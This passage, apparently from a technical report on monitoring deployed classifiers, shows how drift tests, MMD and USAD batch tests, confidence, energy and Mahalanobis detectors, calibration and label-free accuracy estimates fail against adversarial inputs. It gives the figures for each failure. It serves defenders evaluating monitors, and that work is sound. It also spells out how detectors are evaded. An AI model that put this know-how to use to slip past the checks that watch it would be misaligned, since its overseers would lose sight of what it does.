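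Eykholt and colleagues also object that tests of defences usually leave out the protections around a model, such as monitoring for an attacker's unusual queries. A defence then has to be almost perfect on its own to pass, so researchers discard measures that would only slow an attacker down or expose the attempt.

These criticisms are persuasive about how attackers work, but they do not show that confident errors are rare. A low-effort change moved the Mimikatz file's score from −852 to +999, almost the top of Cylance's scale. In the Android study, an attacker who saw only labels defeated most detections with random additions, without using gradients. Evtimov and colleagues agree that crude attacks are more probable but consider them just as hard to defend against. There is less evidence on how often low-effort changes produce *confident* errors. The Mimikatz result is a single file, and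 the label-only attackers in the Android study stopped as soon as the label changed, whatever the confidence.

It makes sense to start with easy changes already seen in the same application and test how confident the resulting errors are. The next step is to test against an attacker with full knowledge of the system to estimate the worst case. That case may be realistic for a product that attackers can install and take apart.

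### Why public records miss silent failures

The 4,600 uncertain samples exclude any phishing page that the commercial detector confidently classified as legitimate. The 100 adversarial examples therefore show which techniques produced uncertain results, but not how many altered pages passed with high confidence or which techniques those pages used.

The PyPI figures have a similar limit. Montaruli and colleagues took their list of malicious packages from two public databases and their own checks of packages the detectors flagged. Both models missed 100 of the 354 packages on that list. A package that the detectors missed and that was in neither database would count as harmless, and the 26% share of disguised packages covers only those that a detector caught.

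The Cylance flaw is known because outside researchers looked for it and published their findings. NIST describes such findings as demonstrations that did not lead to real-world attacks. But a criminal who had exploited the flaw first would have left little more than a log entry for a file with an excellent safety score. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also checks a random sample of the inputs that the model confidently accepted.

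### NIST's advice on mitigation

In November, NIST (2026) released the draft of its next taxonomy, which it described as focused on attacks on agentic systems (AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks) and ways to mitigate those attacks. The March 2025 edition covers attacks on classifiers in detail, under the name "evasion".

That edition lists three types of mitigation that have held up against strong attacks. Adversarial training is one, but it reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee against $L_2$ perturbations up to a certain size, though typically only for some inputs. Formal verification mathematically proves properties of a model's output but requires a lot of computation. All three strengthen the classifier. NIST expects detecting adversarial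 inputs to be no easier than strengthening the classifier, and points out that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

Each guarantee applies only to the changes it was designed for. A proof about small $L_2$ perturbations, for example, does not cover malware padded with harmless code.

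## Testing monitors that look only at the inputs

In the worked example, no monitor that looked only at the inputs could separate attacks from ordinary data much better than chance. Experiments on real images mostly gave similar results, with a few exceptions for crude attacks.

### How drift monitors compare traffic with reference data

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes how a drift monitor works for a service that handles only tabular data. For a numerical feature, the software divides the range of values into equal intervals and calculates the share of values in each. For a categorical feature, it calculates the share of each category. It does this for both a baseline, which is either the training data or past production data, and the latest window of traffic. The default threshold for the distance between the two distributions is 0.3 for every feature.

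Google Cloud's *Monitor features*, which documents a related service with the same default, specifies the distances. For categorical features, the software uses the largest change in any one category's share. For numerical features, it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ lie from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

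$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of values in interval $i$. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The owner also chooses which time windows the monitor compares. In one of Microsoft's examples, a monitor that runs on January 31 compares the previous seven days with January 1 to 24. Recent production data is a risky baseline for security, because attacks that began before January 24 would count as normal.

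The statistical tests in Microsoft's software include the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Unlike a fixed distance threshold, a statistical test becomes more sensitive as the window of data grows.

### How a few attacks disappear in a large window

Suppose a window contains 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and each attack raises some feature by 0.1 standard deviations. The feature's mean rises by

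$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

standard deviations. The standard error of a mean over a million requests is $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$ standard deviations, so the shift is one hundredth of a standard error. A test of the mean with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm about 5.001% of the time.

Testing many features together hardly helps. If the attacks moved 10,000 independent features in this way, the squares of the shifts, with each shift measured in standard errors, would add up to 1. That is small compared with the chance variation in the same sum for clean traffic, which has a standard deviation of about 141.

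If $k$ of $n$ requests are attacks, and each shifts a feature by $\delta$ standard deviations, the feature's mean moves by $k\delta/\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. With $\delta = 0.1$, it would take 30,000 attacks to move the mean by three standard errors in a window of a million requests. Shorter windows dilute the attacks less, but even in a window containing nothing except the original 100 attacks, the mean would shift by only one standard error.

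A distance threshold of 0.3 is far less sensitive still. If attacks make up a share $f$ of the traffic and the rest matches the baseline, neither of Google's distances can exceed $f$. So attacks would have to make up at least 30% of requests to trigger an alert, however unusual they were. Google also lets owners save money by monitoring only a sample of requests. A 10% sample would contain about ten of the 100 attacks.

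Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, measured dilution on a table of 137.5 million rows from the e-commerce company Trendyol. They added an artificial label to each row, changed some of the labels and ran five tests that compared features and labels together. No test reliably found the changes when they affected 0.57% of the rows (about 780,000) or fewer. When 5% to 10% of the rows were changed, the best test flagged 80.4% of the affected stretches of data, with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm on every stretch, affected or not, because some columns behaved like identifiers. These were label changes rather than attacks, so the percentages indicate only roughly how a drift monitor would respond to an attacker.

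Tests on inputs can miss an attack even when it alters every input. Pullu and colleagues also repeated an earlier benchmark on samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in which a simple attack had altered 10%, 50% or all of the images. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the pixels never detected the attack, and a maximum mean discrepancy test detected it in one of 15 comparisons.

### Carlini and Wagner's tests of pixel detectors

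Carlini and Wagner had found similar weaknesses in 2017, when they tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used an MNIST classifier with 99.4% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.5%. Their simulated attackers had zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. Many of the original papers had relied on simple attacks, such as one that changes every pixel in a single step. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that causes a misclassification.

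All ten detectors failed against the attacker who had their parameters. Some use the classifier's activations, and others run the classifier with random changes or on a blurred image. The rest work from the pixels, and several of these failed even against an attacker who ignored the detector.

One of the pixel detectors used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

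$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The inputs $x$ and $x'$ come from one distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If the distributions are the same, inputs are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the result is zero. With finite samples the result is rarely exactly zero, so the software repeats the calculation 1,000 times, shuffling the images between the two groups each time. It raises an alarm if the original result is larger than nearly all the results from the shuffled groups.

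On MNIST, 50 images altered by simple attacks were enough for the test to raise an alarm, but 100 images altered by the stronger attack were not. On CIFAR-10, the test failed to detect the attack even when Carlini and Wagner altered all 10,000 test images. Every image in the suspect group was an attack, so there were no clean images to dilute the signal. Carlini and Wagner doubt that a defender would ever have such a group to test.

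Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of patterns. The first patterns account for most of the variation among the training images, and the last ones account for almost none. On MNIST, adversarial images contained far more of the last patterns than natural images did, and the detector caught attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

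Carlini and Wagner traced this success to the blank border that MNIST's creators left around each digit. The top two rows of pixels are entirely blank 99.9% of the time. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mainly of border pixels, which the attacks often changed. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector did not distinguish natural from adversarial images on that dataset. A team whose detector works well on its own data should find out which pixels or fields are responsible, because an attacker may be able to leave them unchanged.

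The neural-network detectors caught about 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, but an attacker who knew a detector's parameters evaded it every time. Doing so raised the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation only from 2.05 to 2.31.

### Density models and reconstruction error

Density models and reconstruction detectors are designed to score each input separately, so ordinary traffic doesn't dilute the evidence. The density monitor in the worked example had the true density of the data. A real one needs a density model, which learns a function $p(x)$ by making the log-density, or log-likelihood, of the training data as high as possible.

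One type of density model, the normalising flow, uses a reversible neural network $f$ to turn an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers, $z = f(x)$. Training fits the network so that these numbers follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard normal. The log-likelihood of an image is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term, called the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space around the image.

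Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the animals and vehicles in its training set. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.39, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so the typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of the typical CIFAR-10 test image.

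Two other types of density model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers. But a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. The effect persisted in a flow whose volume term was the same for every image, so the volume term, which was first suspected, can't be the only cause. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference in likelihood to the average and variance of each dataset and the shape of the learned density.

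A normal distribution shows why variance matters. If an input has 3,072 independent standard normal features, halving each feature's deviation from the mean raises a typical input's log-density by about 1,150. The log-density of ordinary samples has a standard deviation of about 39, so no ordinary sample would be nearly this close to the centre. A monitor that flags only low density would still give the input a better score than any ordinary sample. The typicality test would catch it, although that test missed the attack in the worked example.

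House numbers are not adversarial examples. A density model may catch some attacks, because adding fine noise to a smooth photograph could well lower the likelihood the model assigns to it. But a high likelihood does not show that an input is ordinary, so it does not justify letting a request through without other checks.

A reconstruction-error detector identifies unusual inputs without estimating density. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an input into a much shorter list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. The error is the distance between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $r(x)$, usually $\lVert x - r(x) \rVert_2$. An autoencoder trained on ordinary inputs should rebuild them well and strange ones badly, so the monitor flags inputs with large errors.

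The reconstruction is never perfect, and a small perturbation can disappear in the error that was already there. Suppose an autoencoder typically misses each number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total error is then $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.77$. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had an average $L_2$ size of 0.169. If the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely and the perturbation is unrelated to the existing error, the total becomes

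$$\sqrt{2.77^2 + 0.169^2} \approx 2.78$$

which is an increase of about 0.2%. A confident error may need a larger perturbation, but even one three times the size would raise the total by less than 2%. Ordinary photographs differ far more than this, because busy scenes are harder to rebuild than plain ones.

### Testing small batches with USAD

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026), short for Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, proposed a test for much smaller windows than a drift monitor uses, mostly 10 to 50 requests. Like MMD, the test compares a batch of queries with a reference set of clean inputs. But it represents each input by the classifier's activations just before the last layer, so it is not strictly an input-space monitor.

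Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD mostly detects a shift in the average of a batch, whereas attacks often change how its members vary. USAD combines two measurements of this. The first is how spread out the activations are across the batch. For a set $Z$, with a kernel that gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, the spread is

$$V(Z) = 1 - \text{average similarity between different members of } Z$$

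and the software squares the difference between the spreads of the reference set and the batch. For the other measurement, the software adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the activations vary together. It then compares these patterns between the two sets, since adversarial images tend to respond less stably to noise. Shuffling the inputs, as in the MMD test, sets a threshold that at most 5% of clean batches should exceed.

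On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten attacks, while the best MMD test detected 75% of them. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. At 1/255, even with 50 attacks per batch, the detection rate was 81% for one attack method and 22% for another.

Those batches contained only attacks. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm when Zhou and colleagues mixed attacks with clean images. The attacks changed pixels by up to 8/255, and the reference set had 100 images.

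| Share of attacks in the batch | 100 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

When attacks make up 1% or 2% of the queries, the detection rate is barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Larger batches help only a little because the reference set stays the same size. With $n$ reference inputs and $m$ queries, the sensitivity depends on the effective sample size, $nm/(n+m)$, which stays below $n$ however many queries are added. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the share of attacks requires an effective sample about four times as large. By that rule, going from 10% to the 0.01% in the dilution example would take a million times as much data.

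A batch of 50 requests containing a single attack raised an alarm 5.0% of the time, no more often than a batch with no attacks. Testing in batches therefore doesn't help against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. It also doesn't establish which requests caused an alarm. Zhou and colleagues can rank the requests in a batch by how much each contributed, but their guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole. A service with 100,000 ordinary requests a day, tested in batches of 50, would have about 100 false alarms a day, and someone would have to check, delay or block the 5,000 requests in those batches.

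Harmless changes in traffic can cause more false alarms. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean test images, USAD's two measurements, used separately, flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches instead of 5%. When the thresholds were raised to flag only 1% of these batches, the measurements still detected more than 99.5% of batches consisting entirely of attacks at 4/255. A team should therefore set the threshold using recent clean traffic from its own service, not just the original test data.

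Zhou and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew about the detector. In one experiment, USAD detected 81.8% of batches of ten attacks and 99.8% of batches of 20. In another, which used a different attack, it detected only 44.8% of batches of 50. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022), an Amazon study, found that statistical detectors performed unacceptably against attacks designed to evade them unless the detectors had over 1,000 attack inputs to inspect. That study predates USAD, and the only results for USAD come from its inventors, so its resistance to outside attackers is still uncertain.

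Batches make more sense where inputs naturally arrive together, as video frames do. Zhou and colleagues treated each 40-frame video clip as a batch and detected 81.5% of the attacked videos with no false alarms, but they tested only 65 videos from two classes.

### What input monitors do catch

Input monitors are good at finding broken data, which is what most of them are for. If a faulty sensor raised a feature by 0.1 standard deviations in all 1,000,000 requests, the mean would shift by 100 standard errors, and a statistical test for a change in the mean would detect it. Google's default threshold, a divergence of 0.3, would miss it, because a normally distributed feature has to shift by at least 1.4 standard deviations to reach that threshold. Data-quality checks catch missing or malformed values directly, and they could also catch an attacker who submits such values by mistake.

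Monitors that look only at the inputs can also detect crude attacks, which matters because many real attackers use simple methods. The MMD test detected such attacks on MNIST with 50 images, but it needed a batch made up entirely of attacks.

A visible patch, such as a printed sticker on an object, changes a few pixels by a large amount. Suppose a patch covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image and the autoencoder in the earlier calculation reconstructs each pixel value there with an error of 0.3. The total error rises from 2.77 to about 4.6, an increase of two-thirds, compared with 0.2% for the small perturbation. A reconstruction detector has a reasonable chance of catching the patch, unless the training data is full of similar stickers and the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct them.

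## Testing monitors that read the model's confidence scores

A perturbation too small for an input monitor to detect still has to change the model's output, so a monitor can look for it in the output scores. Most alarms on these scores go off when confidence is low, so they can catch an attack that makes the wrong class win narrowly, but not one that makes it win by a wide margin.

### From a lead in logits to near-certainty

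The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes:

$$\gamma(x) = z_{\hat{y}} - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} z_j$$

The margin is zero at the decision boundary, where two classes tie. If only one rival matters, confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, as in the worked example, so a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 7 gives 99.9%. With more rivals, the same confidence requires a larger margin. If the 999 other classes of an ImageNet classifier all had the same score, 99.9% confidence would require a margin of 13.8.

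Suppose the true class leads one wrong class by 6 logits, and each 1/255 of allowed pixel change shifts that difference by 4 logits toward the wrong class. The two classes tie at 1.5/255. At 2/255 the wrong class leads by 2 logits, with 88% confidence, and at 4/255 it leads by 10, with 99.995%. An attacker can therefore turn a marginal error into a confident one with little extra perturbation. If a monitor flags predictions below a confidence threshold, raising that threshold from 90% to 99.9% would send many more ordinary inputs to review and still miss the error at 4/255.

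Real networks don't respond this evenly, but Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found the same pattern in 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the pixels in many small steps to increase the classifier's error, within a fixed limit per pixel. The attack did not take the detectors into account. A low-confidence alarm had an AUROC of 37% when pixels could change by up to 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. An AUROC below 50% means that attacked images usually got higher confidence than clean ones. The same alarm separated photographed house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 89%, so an alarm's good result on out-of-distribution inputs doesn't show that it will detect attacks.

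### Attacks that stop at the boundary

DeepFool, another common attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The altered input lies close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes are nearly tied and confidence can't be much above 50%, so a low-confidence alarm has a fair chance of catching it.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors against both kinds of attack. All 16 work with an existing classifier and need no retraining. One of them uses the energy score, which summarises all the logits in one number:

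$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The monitor flags high energy because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce low logits for every class. Unlike confidence, energy changes when all the logits rise by the same amount. For logits of 10, 2 and 1, the energy is almost exactly −10, the negative of the largest logit. An attack that pushes the wrong class's logit up to 30 lowers the energy to about −30, so the monitor rates the image as exceptionally normal.

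The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The Mahalanobis detector uses activations instead of output scores. It measures how far the activations are from the average for the nearest class, adjusted for their normal variation.

| Attack | Permitted change | Maximum confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Up to 4/255 per pixel, in many steps | 4.08% | 0.12% | 99.95% |
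| FGSM | Up to 4/255 per pixel, in one step | 70.45% | 74.42% | 52.93% |
| DeepFool | As little as it takes to change the class | 60.76% | 63.79% | 49.18% |
| Masked PGD | Any change within a patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 22.21% | 10.64% | 89.98% |

Against PGD, the energy score ranked the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in 99.88% of pairs. The patch attack, which leaves a visible mark on the image, also evaded both output scores. Both scores did better against FGSM, which raises the wrong class's logit more crudely, in a single large step.

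The Mahalanobis detector did almost the reverse, catching practically every PGD image but performing near chance on FGSM and DeepFool. Testing it only with PGD would give a badly misleading result. None of the 16 detectors handled all four attacks on this classifier. The best worst-case AUROC, from a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, was only 51%.

Maximum confidence detected DeepFool much better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 87%, than on ImageNet. The difference probably comes from the clean images. Lorenz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 95% accurate, and such classifiers are confident about most ordinary images, so an image whose top two classes nearly tie stands out. Their ImageNet classifier was only 76% accurate and presumably gave many clean images middling confidence too. A low-confidence alarm therefore works best on easy tasks, and even there it works only against attackers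 who stop soon after the predicted label changes.

### Looking for too much confidence

An AUROC near 0% is as informative as one near 100% if the monitor's owner knows to reverse the score. In Lorenz and colleagues' test against PGD, an alarm for unusually *low* energy would have had an AUROC of 99.88%, and an alarm for unusually high confidence would have reached 96%. PGD raised the wrong class's logit so far that the result no longer looked like an ordinary confident prediction.

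To use this signal, a team has to log the logits or the energy, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 for any two-class margin above about 17. The stored probability is therefore the same for a margin of 17 and a margin of 40.

Reversing the alarm makes it worse against the other attacks. The reversed energy score would have an AUROC of 26% on FGSM and 36% on DeepFool. A two-sided alarm, which flags unusually high or unusually low energy, could catch some attacks of both kinds. But if the team will tolerate false alarms on only 1% of ordinary inputs, it has to divide that 1% between the two sides, perhaps allowing 0.5% on each.

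The excess can also be absent. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran PGD against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the same limit of 4/255 per pixel, and found an AUROC of 49% for the energy score. Neither the ordinary alarm nor the reversed one would have done better than guessing. The two experiments used the same nominal attack, limit and type of network, so the difference presumably comes from details such as the number of steps or the particular trained weights. On the other three networks they tested, the energy score's AUROC under PGD was between 56% and 68%, so attacked images had slightly higher energy than clean ones.

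Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 existing detectors against ten attacks that were not designed to evade them. Averaged over the attacks, the AUROCs ranged from 47% to 71% across detectors and networks. Their own detector, which combines energy with two other measurements, averaged between 62% and 72%. Overall performance was weak, as in Lorenz and colleagues' results, but it did not vary as widely.

Replications also support the Mahalanobis detector's advantage against PGD, though not its near-perfect score. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh measured AUROCs of 72% to 88% for the detector, with higher values for larger perturbations. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis detector generally held up better under attack than detectors based on output scores.

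An attack's effect on confidence depends partly on the network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a baseline network averaged 64% confidence in its wrong answers under PGD. Adding a component that amplified some of the network's activations raised the average to 87%, while using it to dampen them lowered the average to 44%. A threshold for excessive confidence that works for one version of a model may therefore fail after the next update.

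An attacker also doesn't need unusually high confidence. If a model is typically 99% confident on clean images, a wrong answer at 99% is harmful but looks ordinary. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tested a more elaborate detector, which examines how an image's logits change when noise is added. Its inventors had reported that it caught 99% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. It caught at most 2.2% of attacks whose logits resembled those of ordinary images, even at a 5% false alarm rate. An alarm for excess confidence is easy to add and useful against careless attackers, but a team shouldn't rely on it against anyone who knows it is there.

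### Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar

The attacks so far began with images of the kind the classifier was built for. An attacker can also begin with another kind of image, such as a logo shown to a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier tends to give such an image low confidence if it is unaltered, so an out-of-distribution detector has a good chance of catching it.

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested what happens when the attacker also alters the image. They took pictures from five sources unrelated to CIFAR-10 and perturbed each one until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. Then they ran two detectors on the altered images. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, slightly changes the input to raise the model's confidence, and flags the input if confidence is still low. The other detector relies on a classifier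 trained to spread its probability evenly over all classes for artificially generated unfamiliar images. Sehwag and colleagues set both thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector missed.

| Source of the images | ODIN, changes up to 8/255 | ODIN, up to 16/255 | Specially trained classifier, up to 8/255 | Specially trained classifier, up to 16/255 |
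|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the alterations, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every source, and the specially trained classifier detected 83.5% of those from ImageNet and 88.3% of those from VOC12. An attacker who wants a confident answer in a chosen class needs to do little extra to evade either detector, because both flag low confidence.

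There are reasons to doubt the two best results in the table. ODIN caught nearly all the altered noise on one type of network but missed nearly all of it on another. The specially trained classifier still caught many attacks even when Sehwag and colleagues put no limit on the perturbation. They suspect that the training left the attack without useful gradients to follow. If so, the classifier's lower miss rates may be due to a weakness in the attack rather than the strength of the detector.

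Some attacks of this kind produce only moderate confidence. Sehwag and colleagues also altered 30 harmless images until Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service classified them as objectionable. They could see only the service's scores, needed an average of 3,000 queries per image, and reached an average confidence of 70%. An alarm for low-confidence predictions might have caught some of these images.

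### High confidence far from the training data

One might hope that confidence falls as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks the opposite happens. The theorem concerns what happens when someone multiplies every number in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Under a mild condition, for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

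$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof uses the simple structure of a ReLU network. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so after a finite number of crossings it stays in one region for good. There the logit for class $i$ is $\alpha\, v_i \cdot x + a_i$, where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are fixed, and the lead of class $k$ over class $i$ is

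$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_i) \cdot x + (a_k - a_i)$$

If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the first term grows without limit, and softmax gives $k$ a confidence approaching 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest value, which happens for almost no inputs under the mild condition that no two classes have the same $v$ in any region.

The theorem is about inputs that move arbitrarily far from the data, whereas an adversarial perturbation of 4/255 per pixel keeps an image close to a real photograph. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which pushes pixel values so far outside the valid range that a basic data-quality check would reject them. But when they clipped the scaled noise back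 to the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

The theorem does not apply to some newer designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can approach 1 only if one logit's lead grows without limit. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, prevents this by keeping the logits bounded. But the bound may still be loose enough to allow a lead of 20 over a single rival logit, at which confidence reaches 99.9999998%. Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit grows faster than the others as the activations grow.

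A network trained to have low confidence far from its training data can still be overconfident near that data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and everything near them. They tested an alarm that flags low-confidence predictions on images that an attack had altered to raise confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the alarm's AUROC rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on altered noise, but only from 3.4% to 51.2% on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, which is about as good as guessing. The training lowered average confidence on these photographs from practically 100% to 63%, not enough to make the alarm useful on that dataset. The alarm worked better on house numbers, where its AUROC reached 78%.

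### Why calibration does not help

Teams often respond to overconfident models by calibrating them. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, 90% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

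$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions on a particular kind of data. If a model classifies 10,000 ordinary requests with 99.9% confidence and gets ten wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on them. If an attacker then adds ten inputs that the model misclassifies with the same confidence, accuracy falls to 99.8% and the calibration error rises from zero to a tenth of a percentage point. No one would notice that change on a dashboard, even though every attack succeeded.

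Even perfect calibration on clean data is no protection. The classifier in the worked example has it, and the attack succeeds anyway.

The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant $T$. With $T = 2$, a clean input that leads a single rival class by 7 logits drops from 99.9% confidence to 97%. An attack's lead of 20 logits drops to 10, which still gives 99.995% confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so the AUROC of a low-confidence alarm stays the same. With more classes, the order can change a little. Hein and colleagues' theorem also still holds, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by a constant.

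Calibration is still worthwhile because it makes confidence a better guide to ordinary mistakes, which far outnumber attacks in most services. But calibration doesn't show that a high-confidence prediction is safe from tampering.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because correct labels arrive late or not at all, some monitors use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy. The simplest method uses the average confidence on recent traffic as the estimate. A refinement, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled validation data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on new traffic as the share of predictions above that threshold.

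These methods can be useful when image quality deteriorates. Kalita and Singh corrupted CIFAR-10 images with ordinary disturbances such as noise and blur, which lowered both accuracy and confidence. Accuracy estimates based on average confidence were off by a mean of 9.1 percentage points, and those based on average thresholded confidence by 4.9.

Confident attacks move the estimates in the wrong direction. One of Sehwag and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers was 95.1% accurate on clean images, with average confidence of about 98%. Their attack made it choose the wrong class they had targeted every time, with average confidence of 100%. The table shows what the two methods would report if attacks like these made up part of the traffic, assuming that every attacked image scores above the threshold.

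| Share of requests attacked | True accuracy | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 85.6% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

As the true accuracy halves, both estimates rise. A dashboard built on either method would show the model's health improving during the attack.

Confidence also becomes a poor way to choose which predictions a person should check. On a mixture of clean images and images attacked at 2/255, Kalita and Singh found that low confidence picked out wrong predictions with an AUROC of 32%, so reviewing the least confident cases first would have been worse than reviewing at random. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a similar reversal in models that answer questions about images. An attack without access to the correct answers reduced the AUROC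 of two confidence measures to between 26% and 46% in all 24 tests.

A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that unlabelled data and a model's outputs generally don't determine its accuracy without an assumption about how the data have changed. The usual assumption is that confidence relates to accuracy as it did before, which a confident attack makes false.

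Labeling a small random sample of requests can reveal a large attack. In a sample of 200, the classifier in the table would normally make about ten errors, but it would make about 29 if a tenth of the requests were attacks. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, a sample of that size would contain an attack less than a fifth of the time.

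## Testing monitors that read the model's internal activations

A classifier condenses a much larger set of activations into its output scores. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) studies a CIFAR-10 network whose last layer turns 512 activations into ten logits. An attack that produces ordinary logits could still produce unusual activations, so many researchers have built detectors that read the activations directly. (Activation probes apply a similar idea to language models.) These detectors catch some confident errors that output scores miss, but how well they work depends heavily on the attack.

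### Three ways to measure a bad fit

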